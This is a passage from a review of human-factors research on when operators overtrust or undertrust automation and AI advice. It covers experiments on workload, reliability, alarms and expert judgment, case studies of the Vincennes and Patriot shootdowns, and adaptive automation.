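An operator can persist in a mistaken choice if she never sees evidence against it, and working conditions affect how much of that evidence she sees. She may be too busy to watch the machine, for example, or its mistakes may be too subtle to notice. Experimenters have varied several of these conditions to see whether they make people more likely to misuse or disuse automation.

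### Workload

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory failed. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which people monitored simulated air traffic, some with an aid that helped to resolve possible collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. The people using it responded faster to the late failure than to the early one, though they should have handled the late failure badly if the aid had made them complacent.

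Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that these participants had stayed alert because they had only one job. They gave 40 people three tasks in a simulated flight, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system detected and corrected malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

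After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In another experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. People therefore missed failures when other work competed for their attention, not simply because they were using automation.

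Poor visibility doesn't seem to explain the missed failures. In a 1997 experiment that Prinzel describes, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the center of the screen, and people with constantly reliable automation still monitored it poorly.

In an experiment by Pearson (2016), participants' trust in automation fell as their workload rose. The 126 participants chose the safest route for a military convoy after an automated tool and a human adviser gave them conflicting recommendations. This finding is compatible with the flight experiment, because an operator with no attention to spare may leave a machine unwatched whether or not she trusts it. In Ranes and colleagues' study, workload predicted how often military aviators followed the computer's suggestions, but trust did not.

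Self-confidence may have the opposite effect. In Prinzel's own experiment, which used a similar set of three tasks, confidence in one's own monitoring made complacency less likely but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload. Self-confidence could therefore protect operators from misuse of automation while making them more prone to disuse.

Removing all the other tasks may not help, because supervising a machine can also be boring. Bhana's *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* surveyed 273 pilots at a major US airline and found that those more prone to boredom reported more complacent behavior. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that boredom caused the behavior. But the sessions in the flight experiment lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thinks people can keep watching a display where little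 happens, so good monitoring in them is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

### Constant and changing reliability

Prinzel describes the three reliability schedules that Parasuraman and colleagues used. For one group, the automation always corrected 87.5% of malfunctions, leaving the group two out of every 16. For another, it always corrected 56.25%, leaving seven. For the third, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes, leaving an average of four and a half.

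The group whose automation alternated in reliability was better at detecting failures than the two groups with constant reliability, which did about equally poorly. The number of failures can't explain this, because the group with the least reliable automation had the most failures to find. By the benchmark for rational checking, that group should have monitored the automation most closely.

Prinzel suggests an explanation based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form an impression of something when they first encounter it, and they don't reconsider that impression while the thing keeps behaving the same way. A change in reliability could prompt them to reconsider.

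The 1997 experiment found the same advantage for alternating reliability, but it came from the same research group and left out the low constant level. We also can't conclude that designers should make good automation less consistent, because the alternating schedule leaves the operator 2.25 times as many failures to catch as constant reliability of 87.5% does. The share of those failures that the operator misses would have to fall by more than 56% for fewer malfunctions to go undetected overall.

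More recent experiments changed reliability gradually. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people online whether blue or orange squares were more common in an image with a 51 to 49 split. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The researchers analysed data from 80 of the 139 people recruited, excluding those whose first answers were so inaccurate that they probably weren't trying.

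At 50%, the aid was no better than chance, so participants had nothing to gain by switching to its answer. At 100%, they should always have switched. In practice, the share of disagreements in which they switched rose by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Over the whole experiment, that is a change of only 10 to 15 points. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Trust ratings didn't change in either group.

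These participants didn't learn whether their answers were right, so they had little basis for judging the aid. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) therefore gave 80 people the correct answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability, as the group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout the experiment than the group that started with a useless one.

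In both groups, accuracy rose and fell with the reliability of the aid, which could happen even if people never adjusted how much they relied on it. Someone who always follows an aid will be right as often as the aid is, while someone who always ignores it will be equally accurate in every block. Accuracy followed reliability more closely in the group that started with the perfect aid, so its members probably relied on the aid more, even after it had become poor.

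People may therefore stay alert when reliability alternates but barely respond when it declines gradually. However, the flight and color experiments differed in many other ways. People in the color experiments had a single task and received the aid's advice on every image, whereas participants in the flight simulation had to look for failures while doing something else.

### Early and recent failures

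If people form lasting first impressions, an early failure should have a large effect. The life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this. After an early error, people were slow to trust the aid again and kept checking it more carefully. Holland and Neyedli's result also supports it, but the 2024 experiment found no difference in trust between people who started with a perfect aid and people who started with a useless one. Its participants had to commit to their own answer before seeing the aid's, which may have given them a different way to judge it.

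*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a Georgia Tech dissertation, varied when an aid's errors occurred. People in that study trusted the aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. An operator's opinion of a machine may therefore depend on when it failed as well as how often. Since the timing is often a matter of chance, two operators with identical machines could reach different conclusions about them.

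### Obvious mistakes

In studies at Cameron University, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003) found that students relied less on an automated aid after it made obvious mistakes, even when it did the task better than they did.

People can trust their own judgment over a more accurate machine without being prejudiced against machines. Suppose a student looking for soldiers in 200 photographs makes 40 errors, all on difficult pictures. An automated detector makes only 20, but ten of them are on pictures where she can see the right answer. Without feedback, she notices ten of the detector's errors and none of her own, so the evidence she has suggests that she is more accurate.

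Dzindolet and colleagues also tried explaining to students why the aid might make such mistakes. The explanation raised reliance on the aid whether it was better or worse than the students, so this kind of explanation can reduce disuse of a good machine but also increase misuse of a bad one. Knowing that a detector of human shapes might wrongly flag a shadow, for instance, makes the error seem less stupid, but it doesn't help people judge how often the detector is wrong.

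Feedback on performance has had mixed results, even though it shows people how often they and the machine are wrong. In Wiczorek and Meyer's product inspection task, it helped people accept a machine that was better than they were, but didn't help them reject one that was worse. Even the benefit with better machines isn't certain, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants underused a good aid despite feedback.

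### False alarms and misses

Warning systems can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Researchers who study alarms call it *compliance* when operators act because an alarm sounds, and *reliance* when they leave things alone because it hasn't. This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one.

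Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images with an automated detector. They set the detector in two ways, both of which made it right 83% of the time. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two:

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
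| Missed mines in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

The detector is equally accurate overall in both settings, but a sensible operator would trust its alarms more in the first and its silence more in the second.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions and was prone either to misses or to false alarms. They complied with warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Earlier work, including research discussed in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), had found the same difference. But false alarms usually attract more attention than misses, which could have affected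 those results. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and the difference remained.

Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount but had opposite effects on behavior, so a trust rating would not have shown which warnings people were likely to ignore. The unreliable aids were right only 70% of the time, and people may respond differently to the rare errors of a real collision-avoidance system.

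Ignoring some alarms isn't always disuse. In the resin plant example, only about one alarm in eleven was real. If responding to an alarm costs $50 and ignoring a real one costs $1,000, ignoring an alarm costs about $90 on average, so the operator should respond. She could reasonably ignore the alarm if a real fault would cost less than about $550. If a fault could wreck the reactor at a cost of $50,000, ignoring an alarm would cost about $4,500 on average.

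In the mine experiment, participants who didn't know the detector's false alarm rate were more likely to report a mine when it gave more false alarms, presumably because it marked more images and most of its alarms were still right. Participants who had been told the rate behaved much the same whether it was higher or lower.

Those who knew the rate also trusted the detector more, but the information didn't significantly improve their ability to tell mines from other objects. The higher trust was hardly a success, because the detector brought no clear benefit. People were right on 81% and 82% of images with its two settings, compared with 84% in their second session without it. This comparison is uncertain because they were also learning as they went along, having scored only 70% in their first session.

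### The cost of disagreeing

An operator may follow a machine because disagreeing with it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomized experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. (Jacob Beck, the first author, is not the Hall Beck of the soldier experiments.) Participants read ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a figure shown with each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

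To reject a suggested figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. This extra work made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to enter a figure, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

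Beck and colleagues' abstract presents the result as evidence that extra work led people to accept incorrect suggestions, but people also rejected fewer correct ones. Performance was measured on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accuracy rose, so the rate of needless rejections must have fallen by at least a third more than the rate of missed errors rose. With a better AI, needless rejections would affect accuracy even more, because there would be more correct suggestions to reject.

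The extra work could have had this effect in two ways. Some people may have accepted a figure they doubted to save effort, which would be misuse. Others may have looked for the right figure, found that it matched the AI's, and changed their minds, which would be a useful check. In both cases, the experiment added work to rejecting a suggestion but not to checking it, since everyone had to read the same tables.

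How hard an error was to recognize mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions to recognize. In one case, a correct suggestion seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% handled it correctly. These figures come from different tables, so other features of the tables may have contributed. Even so, the gap of about 50 points is much larger than the two-point difference from the extra work. Many of these participants may have been willing to check but unable to do it well.

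The experiment also tested first impressions by making the first three suggestions all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This had no clear effect on how people handled the remaining seven, which seems to contradict the life-support experiments. However, any good impression was probably short-lived, because most of the later suggestions were wrong. Some participants may also have accepted the early errors without noticing them, and so had no reason to become more careful.

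Attitudes toward AI were a better predictor. People with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while skeptics rejected more suggestions, both correct and wrong. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task, but only for 1,230 of the participants.

The advantage of skepticism may be specific to this task. The AI's suggestions were right only 43% of the time, so someone who rejected all seven would have been right more often (57%) than someone who accepted them all. If the AI had been right in 95% of cases, skeptics might well have done worse, because they would have rejected more good suggestions and had few errors to catch. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the suggestions helped or harmed people overall.

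### Stakes, accountability and time pressure

Most of these experiments had almost no consequences for participants. Bhana repeats Victor Riley's 1996 argument that operators will monitor automation more carefully when an error could do real harm, regardless of how much they trust it. If this is right, laboratory studies exaggerate complacency.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some indirect support for this argument. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that a lack of incentives caused much of the bias, but the experts' greater knowledge of the tasks could also explain the pattern.

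Experiments that varied the incentives directly have found little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and this didn't improve accuracy. For a typical participant, the offer was worth about 7.5 pence on top of a payment of £1.95. Small rewards also made little difference in Cornelius's firing task and in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task. We can't infer from these results how people behave when lives are at stake.

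Higher stakes might even encourage disuse. In Pearson's convoy experiment, people trusted the human adviser more as the perceived risk increased. If the machine had been the better adviser, this could have led them to reject good advice.

The evidence on accountability is also unclear. In the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but holding pilots accountable didn't significantly reduce errors. Assigning responsibility to operators may therefore change little unless it changes how they think about the job.

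Time pressure may favour whichever option is faster, so it could push people towards either automated or manual control. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, which found that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In that situation, the suggestion is already on the screen and accepting it is the quickest option. The AI in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games was slow to respond, which may have had the opposite effect.

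More time doesn't always prevent errors. In the emissions task, participants spent the same average time, 55 seconds, on the suggestions they judged correctly as on those they got wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. The table below therefore describes tendencies for one condition at a time. The results could be different in a plant that combines several conditions.

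| Condition | Expected pattern | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks compete for attention | Misuse: people miss the automation's failures | Moderate; clear laboratory effect, but short sessions |
| Reliability stays constant | Misuse: people monitor less | Moderate; replicated, but by the same research group |
| Reliability declines gradually | Misuse: people adjust too little | Limited; online color tasks |
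| The machine fails early | More checking and lower trust | Mixed; strong effect in one task, none in another |
| The machine makes obvious mistakes | Disuse, even of a better machine | Fairly strong; several experiments, mostly with students or online participants |
| Someone explains the mistakes | Less disuse of good aids, more misuse of bad ones | Limited; one series of studies |
| People receive performance feedback | Less disuse of better aids, little effect on misuse | Mixed |
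| False alarms are frequent | People ignore more alarms but rely more on silence | Fairly strong for the direction; weak for very reliable systems |
| Misses are frequent | People follow more alarms but rely less on silence | Fairly strong for the direction; weak for very reliable systems |
| Rejecting advice takes extra work | People accept more wrong advice and reject less good advice | One large experiment; small effects |
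| Errors are hard to recognize | Misuse: people accept wrong advice | Moderate; large differences, but between different tables |
| Stakes are higher | Probably more checking, possibly more disuse | Weak; small rewards have little effect, and few studies test serious stakes |
| People are accountable for results | Possibly more checking | Mixed |
| Time is short | People choose whichever option is faster | Weak; mostly indirect |

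## Do trained operators behave differently from students and the public?

Most participants described so far were students or people recruited online, who had little practice at their tasks and almost nothing to lose if they did badly. Pilots, air traffic controllers and missile crews train for years, and their mistakes can kill people. If misuse and disuse of automation came mainly from inexperience or indifference, these operators should misuse and disuse it much less.

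### Pilots and students

In experiments published in the 1990s, Victor Riley gave students and airline pilots the same choice between doing a task by hand and leaving it to automation. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the students favored manual operation even when it was clearly not the best strategy. Lee and See report that the pilots trusted and relied on the automation more than the students did, and point out that pilots are used to working with automation.

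The pilots did not necessarily choose better. Someone who usually leaves automation on will rarely fail to use a good machine, but will often rely too much on a bad one. Cockpit habits are also a poor guide to using an unfamiliar machine in a laboratory. *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (Riley, 1995) warned people who design and certify flight decks about both overreliance and underreliance.

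A survey of working pilots supports the idea that familiarity matters. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward) analyzed answers from 562 pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for a large US airline in 1998. They had flown an average of 11,833 hours, about 3,000 of them in automated aircraft. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to report that the automation surprised them or made them feel like button pushers, and more likely to say that they always knew which mode it was in.

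Pilots with more experience of automation were more comfortable with it. However, pilots with more total flying hours were more likely to say that automation didn't reduce their workload and that it made it easier to miss an assigned altitude.

The survey can't show that using automation made pilots comfortable with it, because pilots who disliked it may have avoided automated aircraft. Only about one in five pilots returned the survey. Hutchins and colleagues also asked about attitudes rather than recording what pilots did.

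*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a paper from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, concluded that dependence on automation leads crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly. It also concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills, as Bainbridge had feared.

Even people who know a system's limits can become too comfortable with it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added that this was not a recommended use.

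### Experts who disagree with themselves

Air traffic controllers have sometimes rejected a computer's advice even when it matched their own earlier solutions. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn recorded how controllers resolved simulated conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Later, they showed the controllers disguised versions of the same traffic along with a computer's recommendations. Some recommendations copied the controller's own earlier solution, and others copied a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they still rejected about a quarter of their own.

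These controllers can't have objected to the computer's approach as unfamiliar, since it was their own. They may have objected to taking advice from a computer, or they may have changed their minds. If a controller who sees the same traffic twice chooses the same solution only 80% of the time, she might reject a fifth of her own earlier solutions even if she has nothing against computers.

Dislike of computer advice could therefore explain at most a rejection rate of one quarter, and its true effect could be much smaller. To isolate that effect, researchers could give two groups of controllers identical recommendations, telling one group that they came from a computer and the other that they came from a colleague. Rejecting a recommendation also isn't necessarily disuse, because a conflict between aircraft often has several safe solutions. A controller who replaces one safe solution with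 another may lose only a little time.

The same problem arises in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. Each time, they did half the images under time pressure.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall and reduced how much time pressure hurt their accuracy. But experts also changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

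The experts never repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how many correct estimates they would have changed anyway. A pathologist who estimates 40% one day might well estimate 45% two weeks later. If some of these changes happened to be toward the AI's wrong answer, the 7% overstates automation bias.

Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, apparently because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. Researchers often measure this weight as

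(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 40% of the cells are tumor cells, and the AI wrongly suggests 60%. If she gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, her final answer would be 48%. With a weight of 0.6, it would be 52%. Both answers would be wrong, the first by 8 percentage points and the second by 12.

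Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates. They call this an anchoring bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has seen. But they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 50% is generally rational for independent advice, and that people typically give advice only about 30%. The experts therefore weighted the AI's estimates about right if it was as good as they were, and too little if it was better, although giving it more weight would have made some errors worse.

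Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This fits Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence. It also resembles Hutchins and colleagues' finding that pilots with more total flying hours were more skeptical of automation, while those with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with it. Experience at a task may make people rely more on themselves, and experience with a machine may make them rely more on the machine. An expert with a lot of both could lean either way, so we can't predict from years of service alone whether they will rely on the machine too much or too little.

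### Cadets and the public

In an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn reported in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to it, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew more were less prone to that bias.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were aged 25 or under.

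Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they had ten trials with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice and could then change their answer. The experiment can't show what they would have done if the advice had come first, and this order may matter for misuse.

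The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. Whether the advice was right was random, so about half of it was wrong. For the main comparison, the researchers used only trials with AI advice in which participants could check all three features of the aircraft:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
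| Did not change their answer to follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the trials analyzed, including trials where the error was impossible. The first row therefore understates how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the total includes trials where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

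The percentages for right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call them rates of algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They say the analysis covers cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the number of trials is about what we would expect if they had included every trial with right advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets each had five trials with all the features visible, and AI advice came in about 44% of trials, which gives about 519 trials. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580.

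If that is what happened, the aversion figures include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Suppose a cadet identifies 80% of aircraft correctly and accepts every correction from the AI. The AI's advice is right in 50 of 100 trials, and in 40 of those she already agrees with it. She would score 40% for algorithm aversion without ever rejecting good advice. The actual figures of about 45% are therefore weak evidence that either group disliked algorithms.

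Even people who keep a wrong answer after correct advice may not distrust AI. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, they may simply be confident in what they saw. People also changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser as with a human one. Cadets did so in 6.5% of cases with an AI and 6.1% with a human analyst, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advisers was not statistically significant in either group.

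The finding about wrong advice doesn't have the same problem, because following the advice required people to change their answer. The cadets probably had more opportunities to make this error, because they more often started with a correct answer. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

But the cadets' greater skill also gave them more reason to stick to their answers. With only two possible answers, a score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser. Some of the public's apparent automation bias may therefore have been a reasonable choice for people who couldn't do the task.

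Skill doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, attitudes toward AI, background in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower. None of the other factors significantly predicted these errors. This casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, since people with more background in AI weren't detectably better at resisting its errors. The difference could also come from other parts of military training or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

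Cadets responded more than the public to how the adviser was described, which is the best evidence that they judged its advice more carefully. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so considering it did not help the cadets. In real work, however, a test record is often the best information an operator has.

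A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed much of this, because the two groups had almost the same average score (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1). They differed more on particular questions, such as whether AI is more accurate than humans. Members of the public who thought it is outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

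Timing also complicates the comparison, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue, correctly, that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to believe an AI might well have changed in those three years. The groups also differed in nationality, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

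Half of the advice in the cadets' experiment was wrong, so their caution was appropriate, as skepticism was in the emissions task. Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have done best to ignore the advice whenever they could see all the features.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Trained crews seem to have made opposite mistakes in two combat failures. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. Writers on automation often say that the *Vincennes* crew failed to trust a machine and that the Patriot crews failed to question one.

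The comparison is appealing because the machines were similar. The *Vincennes* carried AEGIS, a naval defense system that, like Patriot, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides missiles to intercept them. Both systems can be set to fire only when a person orders each attack, or to fire by themselves unless someone stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the difference was in how the Navy and the Army used them. The Navy trained its crews to make decisions themselves and warned them that parts of AEGIS could fail, whereas Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode Patriot's default.

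The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when the airliner took off. An Iraqi jet had struck the USS *Stark* a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. AEGIS showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending and that it was a military aircraft.

Accounts differ on what the crew did with the information from AEGIS. *What is Human in Judgment* states that the system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Its source for the episode, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, states that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. Only the first account would be a clear case of disuse, because a crew that didn't recognize the information couldn't have rejected it.

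The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the second version. It found that AEGIS had worked as designed and recorded the plane climbing along a commercial air route. It attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. A crew member had also linked the plane to a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport.

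AEGIS could track a plane's position, speed and altitude but couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was, so the claim that it had identified an airliner also goes too far. The crew had to identify the plane themselves, and they misread or misreported the system's correct readings rather than overruling a correct identification.

The *Vincennes* crew's error therefore resembles that of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who looked at the decisive readings and remembered what they had expected to see. The students' false expectation came from an automated diagnosis, while the crew's came mostly from the battle and the warnings beforehand. Telling the crew to trust AEGIS more might not have helped if they believed they were already reporting what it showed.

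The Patriot shootdowns are a clearer case of people following a machine that was wrong. In both incidents, the system mistook a friendly plane for an incoming missile. But a 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures. It criticized the system's software, displays and operating procedures as poorly suited to the mission.

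Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only with a person's approval. That approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time or no independent information to judge the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who argued that with badly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system."

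The crews did have reasons to trust Patriot. The Army regarded it as a success in the 1991 Gulf War, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory guide, reports that it also intercepted ballistic missiles in 2003 while operators monitored it in fully automatic mode. If a real missile was coming, hesitating could be as deadly as firing at the wrong target, and guidance for ballistic missile attacks stressed that operators would have very little time to decide.

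The policy was dangerous because there were so many friendly planes. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot faced nine missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system mistook a friendly plane for a missile on only one mission in 20,000, it would make about two such mistakes, so two of the 11 apparent missiles would be friendly planes. An operator who approved firing at all 11 would be right most of the time but would still shoot down two friendly aircraft.

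The shootdowns also contradict a prediction about highly motivated operators. In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that disuse of automation might be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, because soldiers have so much at stake, and that such people might not misuse it at all. They noted that some Gulf War soldiers reported turning their automated systems off. But in 2003, Patriot crews approved attacks on their own side even though they had every reason to be careful.

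High stakes may make people want to get a decision right, but how they act depends on what they have learned to regard as the safe choice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite criticism that Patriot training relied on "rote drills" rather than practice in using judgment. Even extensive training of this kind might teach crews to carry out the system's recommendations faster without making them any better at spotting the rare wrong one.

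Better training is difficult to design because instructors can't simulate faults nobody has discovered. Hawley and colleagues also warn that ordinary training and operations don't always develop the skills people need in extreme situations. They recommend teaching operators how reliable a system is expected to be and why it might fail, and often having them learn to do the work by hand before they use the automation. Instructors can also let trainees see the machine make a mistake, since an early error made the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment more careful.

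## Do operators want to decide when the machine takes over?

Patriot crews used the automatic mode by default because the Army had decided in advance how much the machine would do. The operators in Lee and Moray's simulated plants could switch between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. Some newer systems switch by themselves.

Automation is *adaptable* if the person changes how much the machine does, and *adaptive* if the system changes it. If the resin operator turns on the controller because another reactor needs her attention, she is using adaptable automation. An adaptive controller might take over the valves if she stopped responding to alarms. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a report for the US Air Force, lists possible triggers for adaptive changes, including critical events and the operator's performance and physiological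 state.

Adaptive automation could help most when an operator is too busy to think about which mode to use. But it can also surprise her, and it may misread the situation, for example when she ignores alarms because she already knows what caused them.

An operator who says she wants control could mean at least three things. She may want to do the task herself, such as moving valves. She may want to make the plan, such as setting a temperature curve. Or she may only want the right to intervene, such as stopping the controller when she disagrees with it. Many operators would give up one of these and insist on another.

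### Supervising several aircraft

Ruff and Calhoun describe a series of experiments in which one person supervised several simulated unmanned aircraft. Participants assigned tasks to the aircraft, changed their routes and analyzed the images they sent back. The researchers could set the level of automation separately for several of these activities.

In one experiment, an adaptive system changed the level of automation for image analysis according to how well participants were doing on five types of task. Participants performed better on the images and on other tasks than with a constant level. They also felt that their workload was lower, and they preferred the adaptive system. However, they could not set the level themselves in either condition, so we can't tell whether they would have liked to.

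The benefit may not have come from matching the automation to people's needs. In a later experiment with 24 participants, the level of automation changed in response to performance for one group and at set times for the other. The two groups performed about equally well. Perhaps any change keeps people alert, as alternating reliability did in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight experiment. But the groups were small, and the level changed more often in the first group, so this comparison can't show whether the matching helped.

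In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable automation using the same simulation. Each participant did some trials in which the system set the level of automation for image analysis and others in which they set it themselves. According to Ruff and Calhoun, when participants controlled the level, they were slightly better at a separate task, detecting changes, but slightly slower at analyzing images.

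Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level of automation keeps operators alert but adds to their workload. The slower image analysis fits this explanation but doesn't measure workload directly. Participants may also have been slower because they chose lower levels, which left them with more to do.

Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of automation available, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed its recommendation. Less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which the computer needed their consent. Both groups let the computer propose an answer but kept the power to stop it. The two levels are roughly 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users of some AI agents can now choose between similar approval settings. The link with extraversion may not hold for other tasks. An earlier experiment in the series found that the effects of personality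 varied with the task and the level of automation, though it had only 12 participants.

People can want to choose the level of automation and still choose one that leaves them very little to do. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, cite an experiment in which participants preferred changing the level themselves to having the system change it. They reported a higher workload when the system changed it, and found its reasons for switching confusing or inappropriate. But they often selected the highest level when they had the choice.

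Other evidence on workload is more favorable to adaptive automation. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. A system that switches at the wrong moments could still increase workload, as apparently happened in the experiment Melman and colleagues cite.

### Does having a choice improve performance?

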